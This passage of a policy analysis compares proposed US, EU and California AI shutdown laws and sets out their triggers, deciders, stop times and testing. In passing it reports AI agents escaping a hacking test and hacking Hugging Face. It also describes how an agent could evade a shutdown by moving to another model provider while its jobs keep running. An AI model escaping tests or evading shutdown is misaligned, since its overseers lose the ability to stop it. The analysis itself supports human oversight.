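The incident must already have occurred, so the Secretary could not act solely on a test result showing that a model might cause a disaster. The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the same month, would allow earlier action. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk".

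The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover the event that prompted it. The bill's four kinds of incident all exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others. In that event, OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, and an unreleased research model did most of the work. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question without answering it. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". Congress could settle this by ending the exemption as soon as a system reaches anything outside its test environment, and by covering unreleased models.

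### The other bills in Congress

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler duty in his AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy refused because he thought another study would add more delay.

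Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September. According to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service, it would also require developers to install an emergency kill switch.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 15 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, develop ways to discover and control AI agents. WLRN says the guidelines would cover how organisations keep track of their agents, verify who built them, monitor what they do and decide whether a use is acceptable. This would fill a gap, since staff can't stop an agent they don't know about. But NIST guidance is not an order to stop an agent,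 and companies have to follow it only if another law or a contract requires them to.

None of these bills was close to becoming law at the start of December 2026. On 26 November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. The other off-switch bills appear to have stalled after their introduction or, in Kennedy's case, after the blocked request. Lieu will be in a good position to reintroduce his bill, because he joins the House Democratic leadership in January and his party will control the House.

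### Europe's stop button and California's order

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. High-risk systems include those that companies use to select job applicants or assess loan applicants. The person overseeing the system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. If the system runs a furnace, for example, stopping the program must not leave the burners on.

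The EU AI Act requires the deployer, meaning the customer using a high-risk system, to appoint people with the training and authority to oversee it. Under Article 26, the deployer must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty applies to high-risk systems that companies build with a general-purpose model, but not to the model itself.

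An amending law postponed these duties, which were to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of any model that cost more than $100 million to train. The shutdown would have covered training and every copy under the developer's control, but not copies that others had downloaded. Developers would also have had to document the conditions under which they would shut a model down. Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

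In September 2026 Newsom returned to the idea with an executive order. It tells state bodies to study how California could persuade or require developers of the most advanced models to build emergency shut-offs, according to the Hungarian news report *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (Világgazdaság, 2026). Developers have no new duty until the state acts on the results.

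A federal law might limit what California can do. As introduced, the Frontier Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A shut-off requirement does not clearly fall into any of these categories, though a duty to report drill results might. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a version that would let states keep stricter laws.

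### Four questions for each text

In the table, "unclear" means that public accounts of a bill don't settle the point.

| Text | Sets a trigger? | Names who decides? | Requires a measured time to stop? | Requires regular tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, a covered incident that has occurred | Yes, the Secretary of Homeland Security | No | No, only checks after an order |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Unclear | Yes in the Senate bill, the developer | Unclear | Unclear |
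| Stop Rogue AI Act | Unclear; NIST would write guidance | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Partly, a suspected risk | Yes, the deployer's staff | No | No; testing before sale, but no stop drills |
| Newsom's order | No, it starts a study | No | No | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Left to the developer's written plan | Yes, the developer | No, only "promptly" | No; yearly audits, but no stop drills |

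The laws and bills have their strongest requirements on who decides to stop an AI system and their weakest on whether the stop would work. Rules for trading firms, the older model for such laws, are only somewhat stricter. European firms must be able to cancel their orders immediately, and US brokers must review their controls every year.

Congress could add the missing parts to the AI Kill Switch Act in a few sentences. For example, it could require a company to stop all new answers within 30 minutes of an order, and to prove every three months that it can by shutting off one region or a small share of traffic while an inspector times the shutdown. The right limit depends on the harm, so CISA should set it after seeing the first results. Thirty minutes would be hard to meet. When the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5, one user could still reach the model more than four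 and a half hours later.

### The arguments over a mandate

Supporters of a mandate want every large developer to have at least some ability to stop its systems. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that a kill switch would not make AI secure by itself but would set a baseline for emergencies. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that society might eventually want rules on the subject, according to USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*. Major providers already have most of the necessary controls for models they host, so complying would take them little extra work, but a law that requires only the ability to stop a system would also change little. Knight Capital, for example, probably had that ability, since it could have disconnected its router. A mandate becomes valuable when it requires even the slowest company to show in tests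 that it can stop its systems within a set time.

Paul mainly objects to the breadth of such a duty. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. The cost and revenue thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt almost all such software, so his objection applies better to an open-ended mandate. But a prescription checker that runs on a covered model would still stop working if the government ordered the developer to shut the model down.

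The disruption caused by a shutdown is a more serious problem. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown could interrupt business operations overnight and do economic harm if officials triggered it too readily. Guccione expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they are likely to depend on the same few models. Moving customers to an earlier version would avoid much of the harm, if that version doesn't share the fault. This is a good reason for the Secretary to require the milder steps.

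An order based on a false alarm could also stay in force for a week under the bill, if the company took its full 48 hours to appeal and then got no answer for five days. If its customers lost $30 million a day, they would lose $210 million in total, more than twice the damage threshold for a covered incident. Reviewing every full shutdown within 24 hours would reduce this risk without delaying the shutdown.

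Some critics worry more about the government's motives for using the power than about mistakes. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. The Secretary must consult two other officials but doesn't need their agreement, and both serve the same president. The bill does require a report to Congress and allow an appeal to a court. Rejecting the bill would not remove the danger, since the government forced Fable 5 out of service under existing export-control law.

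Leaving the switch with developers, as Kennedy proposes, avoids giving the government this power, but it relies on companies that are competing to release better models, as Világgazdaság notes. Lawmakers could give more than one party a switch, as in share trading, where the broker and the exchange can each stop a firm's orders. For AI, the developer could stop the model, the customer could cut off its own agent's accounts, and the government could order a stop if both had failed to act. Each would need the authority to do its part without waiting for the others.

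Letting outsiders order a shutdown also creates a security risk. A critic named Marlin, quoted by Computer Weekly, warns that criminals might steal a company's shutdown control, fake an order or hold the control for ransom. A company could check an order by calling the department on a number agreed in advance. The time spent checking should count towards the time limit, and drills should include a fake order to see whether staff refuse it.

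Even a perfect switch would not reach every copy, because criminals can run open or foreign models beyond the reach of a US order, as Marlin notes. Lieu's case for his bill concerns closed-weight models, which only their developers can run. He argued on CNBC that these models are already hacking other companies, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). A law that stops them is useful even if it does nothing about other models, but it shouldn't be described as a way to switch off AI in general.

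Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, raises a harder problem for agents. The program that runs an agent may be only 20 or 30 lines long and can be on any computer. If one model provider cuts it off, it can send the same requests to another, perhaps abroad. Nguyen told USA Today that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. He may be right, but a partial stop can still prevent most of the harm, because an agent that has lost its best model, its stolen passwords and its rented servers can do much less. The AI Kill Switch Act would help cut off the model, because the Secretary could identify a dangerous pattern of use and order a company involved in the incident to block it. The bill doesn't require anyone to revoke the passwords or shut down the servers, so a company could fully obey an order while jobs the agent had started kept running elsewhere.
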